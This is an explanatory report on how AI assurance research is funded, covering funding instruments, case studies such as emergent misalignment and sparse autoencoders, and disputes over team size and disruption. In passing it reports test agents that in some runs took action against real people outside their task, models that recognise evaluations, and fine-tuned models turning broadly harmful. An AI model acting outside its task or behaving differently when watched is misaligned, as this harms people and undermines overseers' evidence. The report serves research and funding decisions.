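# How to fund AI assurance research: what the evidence says about team size, programme managers, seed grants and funder experiments

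## What is AI assurance research, and what does a funding structure decide?

AI assurance research develops methods for showing that an AI system behaves acceptably. It includes testing and evaluation, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification), interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and the monitoring of systems in use. It also includes alignment methods (ways of making a system pursue what people intend) if someone can check that they worked. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for this research, and their spending on AI safety as a whole grew between 2024 and 2026. Some funders invite proposals and let reviewers choose, some hire an expert to run a programme, and some give money to an organisation without directing its work. Whether one of these approaches produces more major advances than another is a question for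 metascience, the empirical study of how researchers work and how institutions fund and judge them.

The word "assurance" came to AI from accountancy, and people still use it loosely. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) defines it more broadly, to include managing risk over a system's whole life. *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that Lukasz Szpruch, a professor who spoke at one of its conferences, thought no fixed definition existed yet.

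*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats assurance as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Within assurance, it separates verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) treats auditing as narrower than assurance. Auditors usually examine outcomes after deployment, whereas assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes and can start during development.

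AI assurance research develops the checks that assurance companies sell to customers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024. But many of the checks needed for the most capable models do not exist yet.

### Testing, proof and looking inside the model

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. It gave some agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the fixes: tighter control of internet access,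 monitoring during tests, and a review of how staff design them. Most of the work could resume by October 2026. Internet access made the tests more realistic and informative, but also more dangerous, so a budget for this research has to cover secure infrastructure as well as researchers.

A test shows what a system did under test conditions, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. Casper and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, which found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being evaluated that Apollo's results could not count as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

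Formal verification avoids this problem by covering every input within a stated range. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to require years of expert effort. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the compiled programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

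All of that concerns ordinary software. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about the behaviour of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), as Casper and colleagues say. But it is possible to prove things about the code that an AI writes and the software that surrounds or contains it.

Interpretability researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as deception, hoping to catch problems that don't show in its outward behaviour. Some developers now use these techniques to supplement their alignment evaluations, and some use them to monitor a model's internal state while it runs. Casper and colleagues question how much this adds in practice, because simpler methods that use only inputs and outputs may work as well.

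Casper and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Assurance is then the work of checking whether the AI meets them. In practice the two overlap, because a new training method is of little use to a cautious developer without evidence that it worked, and producing that evidence often takes more effort than developing the method. AI safety is broader than both, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also counts organisational processes and governance standards as part of it. Funders rarely account for the three separately, so figures for "safety" or "alignment" spending usually include assurance research without showing how much.

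### The choices in a funding structure

A funding structure is the set of rules for distributing research money. The rules determine who chooses the recipients, what the money supports (a person, a project or an institution), how much each recipient gets and for how long, and the conditions for continued funding. They also determine what else comes with the money, which matters more in AI than in most fields.

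The Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute, illustrates several of these choices. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the UK government promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits on top of grants in its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged roughly £450,000. The same money could have paid for 27 grants at the maximum or 540 at the minimum, and nothing about the research problem itself determines the choice. Recipients can also get credits for querying commercial models, and advice from the institute's own alignment researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers, so companies that build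 frontier models help to pay for research on keeping such models under control.

Other British schemes are structured differently. The AI Security Institute announced that its Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project. The AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11 million in total, and the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists pilots and prototypes, as well as research, among the fund's aims.

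Funders combine these choices into a handful of standard instruments:

- An open call is a public invitation for proposals. Reviewers usually judge them against published criteria, and the winners then work largely on the plan that they submitted.
- In programme-managed research, a technical expert on a fixed term designs a programme, picks the teams and can change or stop their work. DARPA, the US defence research agency, calls this person a programme manager. Its British counterpart ARIA says "programme director", and used the model for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme on mathematical verification.
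- A seedling is a small, short first grant that tests whether an idea deserves a full programme. It is one form of staged funding, in which each release of money depends on the result of the step before.
- A fellowship supports a person, often a doctoral student or a young researcher, who keeps some freedom to change topic.
- An institutional grant goes to an organisation for its own research plan. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $4 million of general support to the Center for AI Safety in this way in 2023.
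- In regranting, a funder hands part of its budget to other people, who choose the final recipients. The funder gains their knowledge of small or obscure applicants and gives up most of its own control.
- A prize pays after the fact, to whoever solves the problem. Entrants carry the cost and the risk until then, and the sponsor needs a way of recognising a solution.

The purpose of funding this research is to get breakthroughs, which are results that change what other researchers can do or think worth trying. Nobody can observe that change directly, so every study relies on a proxy: citations, prizes, patents, or the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them. The proofs for the 123 libraries are a good candidate for a breakthrough because they make feasible a kind of work that most software projects had dismissed as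 impractical, though it would take years for that effect to show up in citation counts.

### Why assurance is awkward to fund

Success in most fields produces something people can point to, but in assurance research it can consist of an accident that did not happen. Navaie calls this an evidence-of-absence problem, because safety researchers have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things, while capability researchers have to show what it can do.

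Suppose that evaluators run *n* independent tests and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Three thousand tests without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand. Commercial aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Evidence of that strength from testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, and only if the tests were a fair sample of real use, which they often are not. A model may recognise the test, and some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Navaie does not think that the aviation figure transfers to AI, because AI has no comparable accident statistics and its behaviour keeps changing.

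A funder in this position ends up judging its grants by papers and reputation, and can rely less than it might like on the field to check its own work. Navaie examined ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of the central claim, and found none. This was a very small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs up to 28%. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that these checks are common.

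Evaluators also need access to models, which money does not necessarily secure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send queries, read answers), grey-box access (some of the model's internals) and white-box access (all of the internals, with the ability to retrain the model). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and even the second-lowest requires grey-box access and months of work.

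Developers have reasons to restrict access to their models, including commercial confidentiality, as the UK government found, and security. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, it gave access to a group of partners that included Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, as Help Net Security reported. A university team outside such a group can use models with downloadable weights, which Casper and colleagues place 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A funder that can negotiate access may therefore help a testing or interpretability team more than one that offers more money, though access probably makes little difference to work on mathematical theory.

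AI assurance research also studies systems that change quickly. Researchers publish a benchmark, developers improve on it or game it, and soon every good model scores near the top. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A proposal about the weaknesses of one particular model can be out of date before the reviewers have met. Whole programmes can become outdated too, and ARIA had to redirect Safeguarded AI when AI progress overtook its plan.

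Finally, some of the results make AI more capable or easier to abuse. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could also use techniques for overseeing very capable systems to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the concern that some alignment techniques increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk. This also makes citations, the usual measure of success, less reliable. A method may collect thousands of citations because it improves products, and a funder that relies on citations would then count a contribution to capabilities as progress on safety.

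### Why good selection looks like good funding

Funders like to report how well their grantees did. The trouble is that they chose those grantees because they expected them to do well. Written out:

funded average − unfunded average = effect of the grant + head start of the funded

The head start is how much better the funded group would have done than the rejected group if nobody had received a grant. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are outstanding and have a one-in-five chance of a major result, while the other 900 have a one-in-fifty chance. Reviewers identify the 100 perfectly, and the funder gives them grants that have no effect on their chances. The funder can still announce 20 major results from 100 grants, against 18 from the 900 people it turned down, a success rate ten times as high. A second funder that backs 100 of the other applicants and doubles their chances will have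 about 4 major results. It will look like the worse funder, even though its grants led to about 2 additional major results and the first funder's grants led to none.

Funding structures are also hard to compare because applicants choose which funders to apply to. If a scheme with long, flexible grants attracts people who were already bold, the grant terms will seem to have caused their bold work.

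Studies of funding differ mainly in how well they remove the head start that some researchers have before they are funded. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the money or on what terms, so with enough participants the groups start out roughly equal. Such trials are rare because few funders want to leave decisions to chance. A partial lottery leaves less to chance, because it draws only among proposals that reviewers have already judged good enough.

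The next strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or accident approximates random assignment. For example, when reviewers score proposals and the budget runs out at a certain score, the applicants just above and just below that cutoff are nearly interchangeable. Comparing the two groups can provide convincing evidence about applicants near the cutoff, but little about the star applicants or those whom reviewers dismissed outright.

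Correlational studies can cover millions of papers and adjust for field, year and past record, but not for qualities that reviewers noticed and no database records. Even in a huge sample, a correlation may therefore mostly reflect advantages the funded researchers already had. Case histories are weaker still as evidence of cause. They show that something is possible and explain how a programme worked from the inside, which statistics seldom do, but people usually write them about famous successes and rarely about programmes of identical design that failed.

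This ranking is based only on how well evidence shows cause and effect. Most of the strong evidence on funding comes from other fields, and even a flawless trial among biologists would not show whether the same terms work for assurance researchers, who may get less than a week with the system they are studying. A case history from assurance is much weaker evidence of cause, but it may be the only source that shows problems with access or with a programme becoming outdated halfway through.

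## Who paid for the main advances in assurance so far?

Companies, universities, governments and charities have paid for well-known advances in AI assurance research. The five cases below date from 2017 to 2025 and cover alignment, robustness, interpretability and testing. A paper's affiliations show who employed its authors, and its acknowledgements usually list grants and donated computing. Neither is a complete record of funding, because papers often don't mention salaries paid from an organisation's general budget.

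### Five advances and their money

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train AI agents without writing down a goal for them. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted these choices, and the agent trained to get a high score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

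Five of the six researchers on Christiano's paper worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and the paper acknowledges support from both companies. A run on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, so most of the cost of the work was presumably the researchers' time. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and others, who had applied it to much simpler problems in papers from 2012 and 2014. Researchers later used the method to train language models to summarise text and follow instructions, in papers cited by *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023). This made the models more useful as products, so the method contributed to capabilities as well as alignment.

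Randomised smoothing protects image classifiers against tiny, deliberate changes to a picture that flip the classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier runs the original one on many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. If the top answer comes up with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change smaller than

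*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16, and turning a single pixel value from its minimum to its maximum is a change of size 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at all.

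Bosch, the German engineering company, paid for the tight proof. Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, and Kolter worked there as well as at Carnegie Mellon University. The idea came from an earlier paper by Lecuyer and colleagues, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Mostly public and charitable money paid for that work, which acknowledges three grants from the US National Science Foundation, one from the Office of Naval Research, two Sloan fellowships, and fellowships from Google and Microsoft.

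Interpretability researchers struggled to work out what single neurons in a language model represent, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Training penalised the network for inaccurate reconstruction and for using too many features. On an automated test, the features were easier to interpret than neurons, but the advantage almost disappeared in the model's final layer.

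This team of five worked on small open models, and three of them listed Gmail addresses. They acknowledged the Long-Term Future Fund (a charitable fund that often supports individuals), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. OpenAI gave them credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, needed a much larger operation. They all worked, at least at the time, for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, they timed skilled professionals for 2,529 hours, ran the models on 170 tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of human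 time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It also depends heavily on whose working time is measured. On one set of real software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

The paper's funding disclosure names no funder, but five months earlier METR had announced about $17 million in funding through a group of donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR describes this as its first funding on an institutional scale.

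Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, also in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then behaved harmfully in response to unrelated prompts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of this behaviour at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Betley's senior co-author, Owain Evans, runs an independent non-profit and has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programmes, according to MATS's *Owain Evans*.

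Open Philanthropy first recommended $838,620 for Evans's group and had raised this to $1,171,120 by February 2025. By July the total was $1,652,076, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. The stated purpose was to evaluate whether models have dangerous capabilities, but the group found that insecure code can corrupt a model's general behaviour. It might have missed this result if a funder had held it to a detailed project plan. Good Ventures also lists $396,000 for Daniel Tan, a co-author, to extend the work. That money came through an open call, after the striking first result.

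| Advance | Team size | Employer | Funder | Type of money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 6 | OpenAI and DeepMind (one author gave no employer) | The two companies | Company research budgets | Models that summarise text and follow instructions |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 3 | Carnegie Mellon and Bosch | Bosch, for the first author | Company grant to a university researcher | Certificates against tampering with training labels |
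| Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | 5 | EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other small organisations | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, MATS | Charitable support, donated credits and computing | Larger versions at AI companies, then critical results |
| Time horizon, 2025 | 26 | METR | Many donors, with about $17 million through the Audacious Project | Support for the organisation, free model use | Outside reanalyses of the data |
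| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | 8 | Evans's non-profit and others | Open Philanthropy, for the group | Support for the group, then an open-call grant for an extension | A 2026 paper in *Nature*, repeats in other models |

Outside researchers have tested or extended some of this work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, by training it on risky financial data, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. German public money supported another follow-up, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) was an early reanalysis of METR's measure. A longer critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that the time a task takes humans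 is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, with an irregularity for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalised the smoothing proof.

### What the list leaves out

The table can't show whether flexible money for small groups works well, because it has no failures in it. Suppose that charities made 100 grants to small interpretability teams, a company ran ten comparable projects, and each route led to one famous paper. The table would show one paper for each route, even though the success rates were 1% and 10%. To compare funding structures, you need to know how many projects each one funded, and acknowledgements cover only the projects that became papers.

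The answer also depends on which cases are chosen. None of these five came out of programme-managed research, but a list that covered formally verified software would have to include the seL4 operating-system kernel and DARPA's HACMS programme.

The table also can't show what would have happened without the money. In October 2023, a month after Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper, more than 20 researchers at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same basic method. They must have started well before they could read the smaller team's results. Both teams could draw on a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. Interpretability researchers would therefore probably have had sparse autoencoders by the end of 2023 even if no charity had supported Cunningham's team of five. The charitable money did fund an early, openly published version with code anyone could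 run, which is valuable, but less so than inventing the method.

### The changing verdict on sparse autoencoders

A funder that reviewed its sparse autoencoder grants in 2024 would have been very pleased with the results. In May, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model (cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026). Other researchers released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of autoencoders for one of Google's models (cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025).

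Sparse autoencoders looked worse the next year. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Some features may therefore be products of the training run rather than the concepts that a model really uses, which the method is meant to uncover. Leask and colleagues concluded that the features are not canonical units, meaning that they are not the one correct way to divide a model into parts. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on both the 2022 report and the 2023 paper, co-wrote this criticism. In a paper listed by *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that transcoders, a related tool, did better for interpretability.

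In November 2026, Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't directly contradict the observation that started this line of work, because a neuron could still mean different things on different occasions. But it weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features, which Anthropic had done as much as any company to develop.

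The work certainly changed what other researchers thought worth trying, and the later criticism doesn't undo that. If the aim was a reliable instrument for checking models, it is much less clear in late 2026 that the work was a breakthrough. A funder that graded the same grants in 2024 and again in 2026 could have reached opposite conclusions about how to spend its next budget.

### Does company money change the research?

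Companies paid for all or part of two of the five advances, and the other three relied on company models, credits or computing. Two large studies examine how company involvement relates to AI research in general, but neither examines assurance separately.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether they came from teams in universities, companies or both. Among papers published in 2015, those from company teams were 74% more likely than those from university teams to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Company papers also scored 42% higher on the disruption index. In a separate set of notable models, company teams produced 25 in 2022 and university teams two.

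University teams did better on novelty, measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work a paper cited. In 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Among mixed teams, work with company researchers as first and last authors tended to be highly cited and conventional, while university-led work showed roughly the reverse.

Some of the citation gap comes from who is on the teams. Mixed teams' citation lead over university teams shrank from 0.49 to 0.33 on a logarithmic scale when Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, the authors' citation records, year and subfield. They could not adjust for computing power, or for companies hiring people who would have written influential papers anywhere. They also classified researchers by employer, so a doctoral student funded by a company grant counts as academic.

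*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) classifies 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders named in their acknowledgements. Its "industry" category covers any funder that is neither public nor non-profit, so it is broader than the Big Tech of the title. Industry funders supported 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. For 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

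Those medians are more informative than the paper's headline result that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. The percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. This favours small groups, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. For example, if the share of papers with at least *c* citations is proportional to 1/*c*, a group five times as large with the same citation pattern would score less than half as well. The industry-funded group was by far the smallest, with 4,801 papers against 25,190 and 19,820.

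The paper's other findings are modest. Gnewuch and Ruas call industry-funded research insular because it cites other industry-funded work more than average, but by their own measure the other two groups are even more insular. Industry-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than the work cited by papers without a named funder (5.03 years). Funding type had a correlation of 0.133 with citations, which would explain less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% the paper states.

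Together, the studies make it plausible that company money pulls research towards popular, well-resourced topics. They don't show that this money changes researchers' conclusions, which is the bigger worry when they are studying whether a company's product is safe.

Medicine has much better evidence on this. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did no worse on standard checks of study quality, and better on blinding. The difference must therefore come from something those checks don't cover, such as the choice of what to compare a drug with or which results to publish.

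The closest equivalent in assurance is a developer paying for an evaluation of its own model. Here too, the evaluator chooses which tests to run and how much effort to put into them, and the developer would like a reassuring answer. The medical evidence seems much less relevant to a result like the smoothing theorem, because anyone can check the proof, whoever paid for it.

### Access without control

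Companies can reasonably reply that some of this research would be impossible without them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also concedes that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research, including conceptual and theoretical work.

The five advances fit this fairly well. Cohen and colleagues certified small images on a single consumer graphics card, and the sparse autoencoder team studied models with at most 410 million parameters. The emergent misalignment experiments, by contrast, required retraining GPT-4o, which nobody could do without OpenAI's permission. Public funding does not remove this dependence. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges Belgian, European and American public grants, an Apple fellowship,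 and the OpenAI credits that made its experiments possible.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model time from them. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier developer. Barnes also listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. That conflict remains, because a developer that disliked METR's findings could make the next evaluation harder to do, even though it does not pay METR's salaries.

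In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and someone else picks the projects, which makes it hard for a donor to reward friendly researchers. OpenAI, for example, gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and had no say in selection. But donors can still decide whether to contribute to the next round, so a fund that gets most of its money from one donor is less independent than its rules alone would make it.

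When outsiders evaluate a company's models, their right to publish probably matters more than who pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even a short delay could do harm if it means a warning comes out after the model goes on sale.

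## Do small teams make more breakthroughs than large ones?

The teams behind the five advances ranged from three people to 26, but five cases can't show which size works better. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), a study of millions of papers, found that small teams tend to open new directions and large teams tend to develop existing ones. This became one of the best-known and most disputed findings about how to organise research. In October 2026 two groups of researchers used the same database of publications and reached opposite conclusions.

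### How the 2019 study measured disruption

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million works: journal articles from 1954 to 2014, US patents, and software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They calculated scores for 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects, so their evidence on software comes from far fewer works than the 65 million they collected.

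The score is the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had devised for patents in 2017:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a study but none of its references, 20 cite both the study and at least one of its references, and 120 cite at least one of its references but not the study. Then D = (60 − 20)/200 = 0.20. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers treat the study as a starting point and stop citing the work it built on.

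Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations illustrate the difference. One introduced a new model of how avalanches and similar events arise. It scores 0.86 because most later papers cite it without its sources. The other, which helped win a Nobel Prize, reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades before. It scores −0.58 because researchers nearly always cite it along with the earlier work. Wu and colleagues also asked 20 scholars to nominate disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The papers nominated as disruptive averaged 0.215, and those nominated as developing averaged −0.011.

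As teams grew from 1 to 50 members, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for articles, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to write a paper among the most-cited 5%. Funders would therefore draw opposite lessons about team size depending on whether they judged grants by citations or by disruption.

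Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in teams of different sizes. Disruption still fell as the team grew, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to bolder people preferring small teams. They also found that small teams cite older and less popular work, and that small teams' papers take longer to attract attention.

In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans argued that funders should act like venture capitalists instead of big banks and back many small, largely unrelated efforts. He expected most of them to fail. The article makes an exception for projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, which only a huge collaboration can carry out.

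Part of this advice would hold even if team size made no difference to disruption. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single project costing as much as all ten would need a 40% chance to match that. The ten projects lose this advantage if they all depend on the same idea, which is why Evans wanted the efforts to be disconnected as well as small.

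Wu and colleagues also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from five major government funders. Reviewers may have been cautious, applicants may have written proposals to suit them, or small teams may have felt bound to the plan they had submitted. The measurement may also partly explain the result, because the citation data ended in 2014. Many of these papers had only a few years to collect citations, and small teams' papers collect them slowly.

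### Do long reference lists cause low scores?

A longer reference list can lower a study's score even when the research and the papers citing it are the same. In the example that scored 0.20, if ten of the 80 citing papers also cite one of the extra references, N_F falls to 50 and N_B rises to 30, which halves the score to 0.10. If the extra references also add 250 papers that cite them but not the study, N_R rises to 370 and D falls to 20/450, or about 0.04, nearly four-fifths below the original score.

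This matters because reference lists have grown longer as teams have grown larger. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) reports that the average article had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A researcher who ignored this growth could mistake the effect of longer reference lists for a shortage of new ideas.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) analysed a natural experiment at the journal PNAS, which in 2011 began offering a longer, online-only format alongside its usual one. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but had similar team sizes and citation counts. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists accounted for the whole gap.

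Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After they adjusted for references, citations, journal and year, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they regarded as noise. They also objected, with good reason, to the 2019 study's use of percentiles. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, put the median score at about −0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores are so tightly packed around zero that a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others, so a drop of 70 percentiles is a much smaller change in disruption than it sounds.

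Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, replied with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They list thirteen checks from the 2019 study, but none for the length of the reference list, so Petersen and colleagues had found a real gap. Wu and colleagues reran the Petersen model, including its adjustment for references. The slope was positive with five years of citations, as Petersen and colleagues had found, but turned negative again with ten years or more. The same thing happened when Wu and colleagues scored 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, once with five years of citations and once with twenty. This last test is persuasive because the papers are the same and only the waiting time changes, but it leaves open whether the remaining effect is big enough to matter.

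### A very small effect

In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), who had written neither side's papers, tested how much the answer depended on the analyst's choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same 108,322 papers, covering every combination of five definitions of the index, four citation windows and several ways of adjusting for other factors. With each additional author, the index fell by 0.024 standard deviations in the 2019 model and rose by 0.006 in Petersen's. Of the 320 versions, 222 showed a statistically significant drop and 38 a significant rise. The result depended much more on whether a model compared papers by the same author than on the length of the citation window.

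Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the versions they could not defend. They required comparisons within the same author, an adjustment for citation counts, and a window of at least ten years. Of the 60 versions left, 58 showed a significant drop with team size and none showed a significant rise.

The direction of the 2019 finding holds up quite well, at least on this index, but its size does not. Scores fell by an average of 0.0091 standard deviations with each additional author, so a team of seven would score about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation. That gap probably overstates the differences between people, because some authors had only two papers in the sample and their averages partly reflect luck. Even so, a funder with a fixed budget would probably gain more by choosing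 the right people than by choosing the right team size.

Leibel and Bornmann left open whether to adjust for reference-list length at all. A researcher with a new idea may have little to cite. If small teams write short reference lists for that reason, adjusting for length removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) estimates that reference counts account for only about 3% of the link between team size and disruption. If that is right, the choice hardly matters, although an analysis that assumes a straight-line relationship could miss a steep drop among papers with few references.

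### Opposite answers in the same month

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argued that differences in reference list length explain nearly all of the apparent fall in disruption as teams grow. Using 47.1 million publications, they randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their reference lists were as long as those of single-author papers, then recalculated D. Disruption fell with team size before the deletions but rose with it afterwards, whether they counted citations over 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years or without limit.

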